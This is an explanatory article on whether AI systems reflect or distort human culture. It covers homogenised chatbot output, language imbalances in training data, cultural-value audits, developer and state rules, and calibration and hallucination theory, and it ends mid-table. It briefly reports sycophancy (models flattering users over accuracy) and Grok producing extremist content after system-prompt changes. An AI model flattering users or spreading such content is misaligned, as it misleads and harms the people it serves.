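# Whether AI systems reflect or distort human thought and culture

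## What it means to say that AI reflects or distorts culture

Chatbots, image generators and the ranking systems behind social media feeds all learn from things people have made or done, such as books, posts, photographs and clicks. People then read the systems' output, borrow from it and sometimes base opinions on it. Philosophers, computer scientists and social scientists disagree about how to describe this loop. On the *mirror reading*, AI systems mainly show people what is already in human culture, meaning the language, images, ideas and habits that a group shares. The philosopher Shannon Vallor, for instance, described AI systems to New Humanist in 2024 as "mathematical mirrors of our minds". On the *distortion reading*, AI systems systematically change what they took from human culture, or change the culture itself.

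Both sides can claim the following case. Ask a chatbot for a metaphor about time and it will probably reply that time is a river. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, put the request to 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, fifty times each, and the river turned up in 80.5% of the 750 answers. The image is a very old one, going back to Heraclitus, so a defender of the mirror reading can say that the models picked up what people do in fact say about time. A defender of the distortion reading can reply that people surely don't say it four times out of five. But nobody knows whether they do, because nobody has a trustworthy set of human answers to the same request. (Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the figure is a poor guide to metaphors in general.)

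### Three questions and their baselines

Whether AI reflects or distorts culture is hard to answer partly because it combines three questions. The first is whether a system's output matches its human source. The second is whether using the system changes the user, so that someone who would have compared time to a half-knitted jumper compares it to a river instead. The third is whether widespread use changes the culture, so that a decade's poems, speeches and advertisements compare time to a river more often than they otherwise would have.

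Each question needs its own *baseline*, the standard against which distortion is measured. A researcher checking output against its source might use the training text, the answers a sample of people give to the same request, or the opinions of a whole population. These can differ, since people who write a lot online are not representative of any country. For whether use changes the user, the natural baseline is similar people without the system, and an experimenter can get this comparison by assigning people at random. The culture question is the hardest because no one can observe its baseline, which is culture as it would be without AI. Researchers have to estimate it, for example from trends before chatbots arrived or from communities that adopted them late.

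A finding can depend heavily on the choice of baseline. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), the source of the river example, measured how alike chatbot answers are by turning each one into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Comparing two lists gives a score near 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. Answers from one model to one request usually averaged above 0.8, while random pairs from the whole pool scored between 0.1 and 0.2. But most random pairs answer different requests, and Jiang and colleagues caution that the comparison only gives a sense of the scale. Schaeffer and colleagues applied a stricter baseline to the same models' answers, using pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as a river and a thief who steals hours. The typical pair of that kind scored between 0.70 and 0.72, which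 accounts for most of the gap. Some difference remains, because the original same-request pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

Even the stricter baseline consists of model answers, so it does not show what people would have written. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid online volunteers but did not use the results because they suspected that most of the submissions came from language models. If they were right, widespread use of AI is already spoiling the data that researchers need to compare AI with people.

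With a clean human sample, the *collision ratio* could compare the variety of model and human answers. It is how often two independent outputs of a model coincide, divided by how often two human answers do. A ratio above 1 means the model is less varied than people. If 80.5% of model answers contain "river", two answers drawn at random from the pool will both contain it about 65% of the time (0.805 squared). If 80% of people would also say "river", two people would coincide on it 64% of the time and the ratio for that word would be about 1, which would support the mirror reading in this case. If only 30% of people would say it, two people would coincide on it 9% of the time and the ratio would be about 7, even though the model answers are the same.

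A system can also pass one test and fail another. Suppose a model used rivers, thieves and odder metaphors in exactly the same proportions as people do. It might still change a user who would have invented a metaphor but takes the first one offered instead. If everybody did this, the proportions across the culture could stay the same, at least until people noticed that no new metaphors were appearing. Now suppose a model always offered the river, and its users always rejected it and wrote something else. That model would copy human metaphors badly without changing its users. Many researchers also worry about *homogenisation*, the growing similarity of what different people write, make or think. A chatbot could give each of a thousand writers an idea that is new to that writer and still make the thousand texts more alike.

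### Making and using a language model

A *language model* is a program that writes by assigning probabilities to possible next tokens and drawing one according to those probabilities. Tokens are words or parts of words. After "Time is a", the model gives some probability to "river", some to "thief", and a little to thousands of other continuations. The possible outputs and their probabilities form a *distribution*. The opinions in a population and the share of people who hold each also form a distribution, so researchers can compare the two.

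Developers first collect a very large body of text, including web pages, books, forum threads and computer code. They filter it, and their filters favour some writers over others. The model then learns to predict this text in a stage called *pretraining*. The training program gives the model a passage, compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token a little more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

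The product is a *base model*, which continues text and does little else. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, describes giving a large Meta base model the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a treaty on plant varieties. A base model's output also depends heavily on what kind of document the opening words suggest. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) had a smaller Meta base model complete a phrase about time with nothing before it, and the completions ranged from rubber bands to worms. When they put a cheerful assistant's greeting before the same phrase, 87% of the completions were rivers.

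To turn a base model into a chatbot, developers first train it on example requests paired with good answers, which mostly teaches it the format. *Preference training* then makes the outputs that raters prefer more likely. Its best-known form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). As Lambert describes it, developers collect human judgements of the model's answers and use them to train a second program, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model then scores new answers from the chatbot, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert says this stage is largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. Developers now add another stage of training on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Researchers use the term *mode collapse* when a model's outputs become concentrated on a few typical answers,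 since the mode is the most common value in a distribution.

The company that offers the chatbot usually places its own instructions before the user's message. The model processes these instructions as part of the text it is continuing, so they shift every probability that follows. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a few words can make a large difference. Their most effective rewordings, one of which described the model as a poet known for startling images, reduced the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify from 48% to about 35%.

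The last step is *sampling*, which draws words from the model's probabilities. Its settings can narrow the output without changing the model. Suppose the model gives "river" 60%, "thief" 20%, "weaver" 12%, "glacier" 5% and "candle" 3%. A common setting, top-p, keeps the most likely words until their probabilities reach a chosen total and discards the rest. At 0.9, it keeps the first three, which add up to 92%, and "river" rises to 65%. Another setting, temperature, raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while 0.5 raises "river" from 60% to 86%. Jiang and colleagues used temperature 1 and top-p 0.9 in their main experiment, so sampling had already excluded the least likely words from the answers whose variety they measured.

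A person who reads an AI system's output can keep it, edit it, reject it or ask again. Some of what people keep ends up on the web, where it may be collected to train later models. Two terms describe what might go wrong as this cycle repeats. *Model collapse* is the loss of rare content in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. *Knowledge collapse* is the narrowing of what people know because they rely on a source that favours common content.

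### How a recommender system differs

A *recommender system* fills a social media feed or a video site's home page. Traditionally, it ranks existing human posts and writes nothing itself. It estimates how likely each user is to click on a candidate post, comment on it, share it or watch it to the end. It then multiplies each estimate by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results for each post and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

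The weights a company gives to clicks and comments can change which of two posts ranks higher, even if the posts themselves stay the same. A calm explainer might have a 10% chance of a click and a 1% chance of a comment, while an angry post has chances of 8% and 5%. If only clicks count, the explainer ranks higher. If the company counts a comment as five clicks, the angry post ranks higher, with a score of 0.33 against the explainer's 0.15.

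A recommender automatically passes one version of the source test, since every item is exactly what some person wrote. But it can still get the proportions wrong. If a third of the posts in a feed are angry, but only one in fifty is angry in the community as a whole, the feed misrepresents that community. A sensible baseline would be a chronological feed from the same accounts. With a language model, both the wording and the proportions need checking, because it composes new text and there is often no single author to check it against. The two kinds of system are becoming harder to separate as feeds rank AI-written posts and chatbots search the web for human-written ones.

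### The case that AI shapes culture, and the scale of use

Three arguments support the claim that AI shapes culture as well as reflecting it. The first is that a model trained on aggregate human output pools the habits of millions of writers, so a reader who consults it encounters those pooled habits where they might otherwise have encountered one person's voice, and may well adopt them. The second concerns *engagement optimisation*, which means choosing or training outputs to increase clicks, time spent, return visits or approval. What people would endorse on reflection differs from what holds their attention, and a system tuned for attention will supply more of the latter. A related risk in chatbots is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The third concerns *calibration*, the agreement between a model's probabilities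 and the actual frequencies of a specified thing. A model calibrated to the opinions in last year's text will keep producing them in last year's proportions, and people who take their sense of what is normal from it will have less reason to change their views. The standard reply to all three is that people have always learned from imperfect records. Scribes copied what their patrons valued and newspapers printed what sold, but readers still argued back and made new things. This is a good reply to anyone who compares AI with an unfiltered culture, because there has never been one. It is weaker against the claim that AI differs in degree, because a few fairly similar systems now filter the record for a very large number of people.

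That number has grown quickly. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ChatGPT's audience at more than 1 billion people a week at the end of August. Faisal (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* that the figure was about 1.2 billion by early December, up from just over 900 million in February. Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026) gives a similar figure for its chatbot, but counts monthly users. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) also gives a figure of 1 billion monthly users for AI Mode, the part of its search engine that replies with generated text. Adding these figures together would overstate the total number of users, since many people use more than one of these products.

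What people ask for matters as much as how many of them ask. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to sort 37,426 short English requests from a log of real chatbot conversations. They counted 26,070 as open-ended, meaning that many different answers would do. Of those, 58% sought creative writing and about 15% wanted ideas or brainstorming. Another 8,817 had a single right answer, so everyone who asks should get the same one.

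## Whose culture the training data and the developers' rules represent

A language model can learn a belief or custom from text only if somebody wrote it down and put it where a developer could collect it, and the developer's filters then let it through. Each step leaves some people out. Chichewa, for instance, has millions of speakers in Malawi. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) searched the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of web text for pretraining, and could trace 546 Chichewa documents to Malawi.

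### Who drops out before training begins

Some opinions never reach the training data because people keep unpopular views to themselves. Some governments make it dangerous to express such views, while publishing a great deal of their own material. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) traced state media pages in training collections. These pages made up 17.8% of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, so a model that learned Uyghur from this collection would learn a good part of it from government outlets. The share was 8.3% for Turkmen and 5.3% for Arabic.

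Most talk is never written down, and writing that exists only on paper doesn't reach the training data unless someone scans it. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that archives have historically excluded the stories of minority communities, including trans people, and that the internet now records many more of these voices but leaves them faint beside the dominant ones. This is hard to test, since nobody can count the stories that nobody recorded.

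The next step is collecting the data. Many developers start from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of public web pages. In *Q2 2026 Update*, Skrenta (2026) describes its aim as a dataset that represents the open web in "Language, Community, and Culture". But the open web leaves out private messages and most of what people post behind a login, and its mix of languages doesn't match the world's. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares that mix with the languages of the world's speakers and of the datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training data. The last column below shows each language's share of pages divided by its share of speakers.

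| Language | Speakers (%) | Common Crawl pages (%) | Hugging Face data (%) | Pages ÷ speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.5 | 42.1 | 57.4 | 2.3 |
| Japanese | 1.5 | 5.6 | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| German | 1.6 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.6 |
| Russian | 3.1 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| Spanish | 6.8 | 4.4 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Chinese | 14.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Arabic | 4.1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Arabic has about a sixth of the pages that its speakers' numbers would give it, and Japanese has nearly four times as many. (Another 29.8% of the Hugging Face data is multilingual and includes English.)

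Estimates of how much of the web is in English vary widely. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that in July 2026 English accounted for 40.6% of the pages in Common Crawl and 49.6% of the websites surveyed by the firm W3Techs. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026), from a group that studies languages online, puts English at 22% of pages on the million most visited sites and says older methods overlook multilingual sites. The treatment of pages in two languages does make a large difference. In a sample of Common Crawl from August 2026, *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) classed 35.9% of pages as English only and another 25.0% as English plus something else, so the English share is about 36% without the mixed pages and 61% with them.

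Language is also a crude guide to culture. Al Ghussin and colleagues used web addresses to link documents to countries, and found that Arabic pages from Egypt and Morocco differ in their mix of topics by far more than chance would explain, as do English pages from India and the United States. However, the method assigned a country to only 25.6% of documents, and a web address does not reveal where an author lives. The researchers also found that, of the nearly 6,000 combinations of language and country with enough text to analyse, 34% drew more than half of their documents from one website. In 83 cases, every document came from a single site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation.

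Developers next filter and weight the text they have collected. English made up about 93% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 90% for Meta's Llama 2, according to Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*. Both figures are far above any estimate of English's share of the web. Those models are old, and few large companies now publish such numbers. The developers of Apertus, an open Swiss model, did publish their method. For 20 widely used languages, *Apertus* (2025) reports, they kept only the top 10% or 33% of FineWeb-2 documents by a quality score. For all the others, they drew documents at random. So a rambling Turkish forum post was probably removed, while a Korean one was as likely to be kept as any other Korean page. The filter could hardly have been used for every language, because most have too little text to be selective. *DCAD-2000* (2025)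 classes 1,794 of FineWeb-2's 1,915 languages as very low in resources and 10 as high.

Even taking a smaller sample of text can leave out a region. In an early version of their analysis, Al Ghussin and colleagues used only part of the English text, and the Caribbean appeared to have too little material on any of their 14 cultural topics. The gap disappeared when they included all the English text.

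The data used for later training has similar imbalances. Nayeem and Rafiei compared 1,813 pairs of American and British forms. American spellings made up about 75% of uses in a 2020 extract from Common Crawl and 87% in a collection of books. American forms made up 76% of uses across 21 public datasets for later training, and about 81% in the preference and safety data. Schools and newspapers in India, Nigeria and Australia largely follow British conventions, so a writing assistant can make an Indian user's English more American. The people who judge chatbots are unrepresentative too. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) sampled 600 conversations from a website where visitors try and rate chatbots. English was the language of 76.3% of them, but of only an estimated 25.9% of internet users. Arabic, Hindi and Indonesian appeared once each.

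### How models' answers compare with national surveys

None of this proves that a model's answers will resemble those of the people who wrote most of its training text. To find out whom they do resemble, researchers often use the World Values Survey, which since 1981 has asked people in more than 90 countries about religion, family, trust and politics. An auditor puts the same questions to a chatbot, usually with an instruction to reply with a number and nothing else, and compares the result with each country's answers. (Whether a model can stand in for individual respondents is a separate test.)

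*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) found that the more a country's culture differed from that of the United States, the less its people's answers resembled GPT's, with a correlation of about −0.70. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2024) placed five GPT models on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which political scientists use to summarise national values. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which put security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, trust and political participation. Researchers draw the map by averaging each country's answers to ten questions and finding the two combinations of answers that best separate the countries. They can then apply the same formula to a model's answers and measure its distance from any country. All five models landed near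 the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. Telling the later models which country to answer for improved the match for 71–81% of countries.

Newer audits mostly repeat the finding but make its size look much less certain. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. Ten gave enough answers to be placed on the map, and all ten fell in its self-expression half. Yet changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units, about the distance between some countries. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its original answer in 25 of 29 rewordings. Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that noise outweighs signal in 42% of model-question pairs. But their "signal" is the spread *between models*, which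 would be small if all the models leaned the same way. The result is therefore a good reason to distrust any ranking of models by culture, but it gives little reason to doubt the lean they share.

The two models missing from the map were left off because they refused questions. Meta's Llama 3.1 would not rate homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT, an Arabic model, would not answer on national pride. Developers' safety training can therefore keep a model off the map. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that refusals and noncommittal middle answers partly determine where a model is placed, so some answers that seem to show a model's values may instead show caution.

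The Western lean also appears in Chinese models, so having American developers does not seem to explain it. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from both countries, using 19 survey questions about whether acts such as divorce or euthanasia are justifiable. After adjusting for any tendency to give high or low ratings, the team measured how closely the pattern of each model's ratings matched each person's. Models from both countries matched Americans better, and the model's nationality affected the match only about a tenth as much as the person's did. Asking in Chinese, or telling the model that it was Chinese, slightly improved the match with Chinese people. A questionnaire on moral foundations gave similar results, but it is weaker evidence because even the average Chinese person's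 answers to it were slightly closer to individual Americans' than to individual Chinese people's.

Smaller studies point the same way. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025) asked seven models to answer as French people would, and scored them on six cultural dimensions such as individualism. All seven came out closer to the United States than to France, including Mistral Large, from a French company. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, tested an American, a Polish and a Chinese model on people from those three countries. They used the normalised Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one set of answers would have to move along the response scale to match another, from 0 (no movement) to 1 (every answer moves the full length of the scale). None of the three models did best on its home country. The Chinese one, Qwen3-4B, had the worst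 score of all on Chinese people, 0.436, though it was by far the smallest of the three, so the score may partly reflect a weak model.

Some audits go against the trend. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) inferred values from models' reactions to debating points. Qwen's values closely matched Chinese ones, while DeepSeek's often resembled American ones, perhaps because its developers had an international market in mind. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) cites an earlier audit in which GPT-4 matched Chinese values better than American or Arab ones. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) compared 21 models with people in five countries and found that the models' answers were mostly secular and self-expressive, though some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated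 Value Personas* (2026) reports that when researchers ask for a "typical person", the answers resemble those of Catholic Europe and vary less than real people's.

Naming a country in the prompt still improves recent models' answers. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) tested this on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a large Qwen model, and found the largest gains for Arab countries, India and China. So the models contain more information about other cultures than their default answers show. That information may be dated, though. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) found that models were better at distinguishing countries than at tracking changes in one country's values.

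Multiple-choice questions may understate the problem, since few people use a chatbot that way. *The Culture Within* (2026) found a far larger gap between English-speaking and other countries in free answers than in multiple choice. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three leading chatbots for advice on ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, on behalf of users from ten countries. Two other language models rated the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). On average it was 0.76 points more individualist than survey answers from the user's country, and 1.85 points more for Nigeria. Japan was the only country for which the advice was less individualist, by 0.43 points, which Jeripity Venkata attributes to outdated stereotypes. Part of this pattern could also arise if chatbots gave everybody the same advice,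 because it would look too individualist for Nigeria, the most collectivist country on this scale, and too collectivist for Japan, the most individualist. It is also unclear whether the advice ratings and the survey averages are on the same scale, so the direction of the gaps is more reliable than their size.

The audits give good evidence that default answers lean towards rich Western countries in models from several countries. These answers plainly distort the views of the world's population, but they might copy the developers' training text fairly accurately. No audit here checks this by comparing a model's answers with the opinions in its own training text.

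### What developers and governments tell models to say

AI systems reflect their developers' rules as well as their training data. In its Model Spec, a public rulebook, OpenAI instructs its models to take an objective point of view by default and not to steer users towards an agenda. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to give balanced information on political questions and generally to avoid volunteering political opinions, as most professionals who serve the public do. Both companies have to decide what counts as balanced, which may differ from place to place. *Clash of Languages* (2026) tested 14 political topics in 16 languages and found that the position a model treats as neutral changes with the language of the question, though answers in any one language don't lean the same way on every topic.

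Article 4 of China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion of state power. Under a technical document issued by the country's cybersecurity standards committee in February 2024, developers must not collect training data from a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or harmful. The list of such content includes political offences.

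The effects show up on particular subjects. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) put 100 questions on topics sensitive in China to several models. DeepSeek-R1's answers differed from those of the mostly Western comparison models in all ten categories. The answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not differ in this way, so how a company serves a model can change the model's answers on political topics. These findings are consistent with the survey results, because a Chinese model can avoid criticising China's government and still answer questions about divorce much as an American would.

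In the United States, Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, covers the language models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truthful and to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and bars developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, which is itself a political choice, because a government with other opponents would have picked another example.

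A few lines of instructions can greatly change what a chatbot says, as Elon Musk's company xAI has shown with Grok. In May 2025 Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, known as the *system prompt*, and began publishing its prompts. By early July these included a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and within days Grok was praising Hitler. xAI removed the line, and later blamed a wider set of instructions that had briefly been active, including one telling Grok not to be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.

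Models from different makers also differ politically. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, asked models to describe thousands of political figures and assessed how favourable the descriptions were. The kinds of people described favourably differed between Western and non-Western models, and between the same model's answers in English and Chinese. However, most chatbots score left of centre on standard political questionnaires. According to Czolgowski and Iyasele's summary of his work, David Rozado found this lean in tuned models, including GPT-4, but not in base models, which scored closer to neutral.

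### Whether a model without rules would be neutral

The central scores that Rozado found for base models may show that these models have no stable answers rather than moderate ones. Base models only continue text, so they are bad at questionnaires, and random answers also end up in the middle. The result therefore may not mean that a developer could make a model reflect culture neutrally by leaving out the later training and the rules.

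The developer still has to choose the data, which is a more basic problem. Training on Common Crawl without reweighting would give English 42% of the pages and Arabic 0.7%, which weights people by how much they publish. Weighting by number of speakers would give 18.5% and 4.1% instead. For that, the developer would have to use each Arabic page about 13 times as often as each English one, which would also increase the influence of Arabic state media. A developer could defend either weighting, but neither is neutral. Leaving out quality filters is not neutral either, because it lets spam and content farms represent a country.

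Defenders of explicit rules may reply that people can correct for a choice only if they know about it. This seems right but incomplete. Once xAI published Grok's prompts, outsiders could connect its behaviour to particular sentences in them. The American order also lets companies meet its neutrality requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. A reader who knows that a model's makers must uphold socialist values can look elsewhere for an account of Chinese politics.

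Correction is harder when the problem lies in the data. Czolgowski and Iyasele gave the Polish model extra training on the five groups of people it had matched worst, and its overall error for them fell by 16.8%. But elderly Chinese people then replaced elderly Americans as the group with the worst errors. A developer can give more weight to groups already in the data, but with only 546 documents from Malawi in Chichewa, there is very little to reweight, and the only real remedy is to collect more.

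## What learning to predict text preserves and loses

Pretraining pushes a model to reproduce the frequencies in whatever mix of text its developer chooses. This follows from the formula that training minimises, and it is the strongest technical argument that AI systems reflect human thought and culture.

### Why prediction rewards copying

Suppose that a town's cinema has closed, and that the web pages explaining why give four reasons: 55% blame streaming, 20% a rent rise, 15% parking charges and 10% a flood. Call these shares p, and call the probabilities that a model gives to the same four reasons q. When the training program comes to one of these pages, it computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the reason on the page. If the model gave streaming 55%, a page that blames streaming brings a penalty of 0.60. If it gave the flood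 10%, a page that blames the flood brings 2.30. The average penalty over all the pages is the *cross-entropy*, H(p,q), and it has two parts:

H(p,q) = H(p) + KL(p||q)

H(p), the *entropy* of the text, is the average penalty that even a perfect predictor receives, because the pages give different reasons and nobody can know which comes next. In this example it is 1.17, and training can't reduce it. KL(p||q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra penalty for giving probabilities that differ from the text's shares. It is the average over the pages of the logarithm of p divided by q, and it is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. A model that exaggerated the majority, with about 81% for streaming and 11%, 6% and 3% for the rest, would have an average penalty of 1.35 and so a divergence of 0.18. A model that gave every reason 25% would have a divergence of 0.22. The model with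 the lowest possible loss gives streaming exactly 55%, the rent rise 20%, and so on. The same result holds for real models, which predict one token at a time, because the penalty for a whole text is the sum of the penalties for its tokens.

No real model reaches the minimum, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple reason to expect the broad shares to come out about right. Suppose the model gives streaming 70%, when its share in the training text is 55%. We then multiply the model's probability for streaming by a factor s and rescale all four probabilities so that they add up to 1. At s = 1, the loss increases with s at a rate of 0.70 minus 0.55, or 0.15, so a slightly smaller s would reduce the loss. If the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, training will lower streaming's probability until the gap closes.

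In a small, direct test, *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) trained four older or smaller models on pairs of conflicting facts and then measured the probability they gave each version. GPT-2 XL gave the two versions 43% and 41% on average, and the other three models split just as evenly. The models preserved the disagreement in the text, but imperfectly, since between 15% and 31% of the probability went to answers in neither version.

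Models retain rare content less well than common content. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked OLMo, an open model, through training and found that the model's chance of recalling a fact correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of how often the fact appeared in the training text. The pattern held in every language tested, appeared early and strengthened as training continued. So a model may not learn a belief that appears on only a handful of pages, even if the developer's filters let those pages through.

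### Matching the text, the truth or the population

The word "calibrated" is ambiguous on its own, because a model can be calibrated to three different things. Calibration to the frequencies of text means that the model gives streaming as the cause 55% of the time because 55% of the pages do. Calibration to the truth means that 55% of the answers to which the model assigns a 55% probability are correct. Calibration to a population means that the model gives each answer as often as some group of people does, such as the residents of the town.

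These can differ even in the cinema example. If the rent rise really closed the cinema, a model that copies the pages perfectly gives the true explanation only 20% of the time. If a few film enthusiasts wrote most of the pages, the pages may not reflect what the residents as a whole think.

On some questions, though, learning to predict text does seem to give models confidence that matches how often they are right. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers from a model to each trivia or mathematics question, grouped them by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. "Paris" and "It's Paris" would count as the same answer. The researchers then checked whether, for example, the most common answer was right 70% of the time when confidence was 70%. In more than 650 tests of base and tuned models with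 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), nearly all the base models passed this check when they answered directly. The small ones did about as well as the large ones.

Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by extending the argument about the factor s from exact wordings to meanings. An overconfident base model could reduce its loss by giving less probability to every phrasing of its most likely answer. To do so, before writing the first word, it needs some internal estimate of which answer it will give. The explanation correctly predicts two failures of calibration. Many models were overconfident after preference training, which does not minimise cross-entropy. Base models also became miscalibrated in mathematics when they wrote out their reasoning first, because they could not predict in advance where it would lead.

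This is probably the best evidence for the mirror reading, since it shows that prediction can preserve the balance between meanings as well as between words. But quiz questions are a favourable case. Most people who write down the capital of France get it right, so a model that matches the text will also match the truth. With common misconceptions, matching the text means repeating the mistake, and Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors in their training data. The length of the answers is another limit. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) points out that earlier work on calibrated meanings covered short answers that needed only one step.

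A model that is calibrated to the truth can also give many false answers. If it assigns 30% confidence to each answer and 30% of them are right, it is perfectly calibrated even though the other 70% are wrong.

### Why a faithful model states falsehoods

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model calibrated to text can be expected to make false statements even if every sentence it learned from was true. Their theorem applies to arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from a rule. One of their examples is what a particular woman had for lunch last Tuesday, where, and why.

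The argument starts from an old statistical result, the Good–Turing estimate. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 reports of people's lunches, and 200 of them describe a lunch that no other report mentions. Then about 20% of any *further* reports will describe lunches that are missing from the collection. A model that matches the frequencies of real lunch reports therefore has to give about 20% of its probability to lunches it has never seen. It has no way to tell which unseen lunches really happened, and there are vastly more false ones than true ones. Almost all of that 20% therefore goes to lunches that never took place. In Kalai and Vempala's inequality, which holds with at least 99% probability over the choice of training data,

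rate of false statements ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − small corrections

The corrections shrink as the training data grow and as the possible falsehoods outnumber the facts. The result depends on simplifying assumptions, including that each document contains at most one such fact and that no unseen fact is far more likely than the others.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) extends the theorem to models that answer questions and to training text that contains plenty of "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper also proves, more generally, that a model's error rate is at least roughly twice the rate at which its probabilities would misclassify statements as valid or invalid. This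 helps to explain which parts of culture models preserve. Grammar, spelling and politeness follow patterns that recur in millions of documents, and national capitals appear often, so models rarely get them wrong. One-off details follow no pattern, so models replace them with plausible inventions.

None of this makes false statements inevitable in a finished chatbot. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would make no false statements, but its output would no longer match the text. The 2026 paper therefore predicts that well-behaved models will be poorly calibrated to text. OpenAI's GPT-4 became less well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues argue that false statements persist because tests give no credit for admitting ignorance. On one factual quiz, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question,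 and over three quarters of its answers were wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Learning to predict text sometimes makes a model favour the truth more than the text does. According to *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), models trained on contradictory answers tend to give the correct one a higher probability, even when right and wrong answers are equally common. Correct answers to a mathematics problem share a rule, which may make them easier to learn than scattered mistakes. No such rule favours the true account of a particular event, such as why a cinema closed.

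We also need separate evidence that a model's probabilities match how often people in a population give each response. *Predict the Next Word* (2024) used passages for which many people had each supplied the next word, and compared the spread of their words with the probabilities from GPT-2, BLOOM and an early ChatGPT. All three models matched the human spread poorly. These models are old, and guessing how somebody else's sentence continues is an odd task, but the study shows that training on human text does not guarantee a match with a given group of people.

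### How sampling changes the picture

A model that copies the text's frequencies perfectly can still give users a distorted view, because its developer has to decide how to draw answers from it. A simple measure of the change is the *collision probability*, the chance that two independent answers match. For the cinema pages it is 0.55² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10², or 0.375. One divided by 0.375 is about 2.7, so the four unequal opinions are about as varied as 2.7 equally likely ones.

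The table shows the effect of the sampling settings from the first section on a model that has learned the four shares exactly. The collision ratio in the last column is each row's collision probability divided by 0.375.

| Sampling | Streaming (%) | Rent (%) | Parking (%) | Flood (%) | Collision probability | Equally likely answers | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
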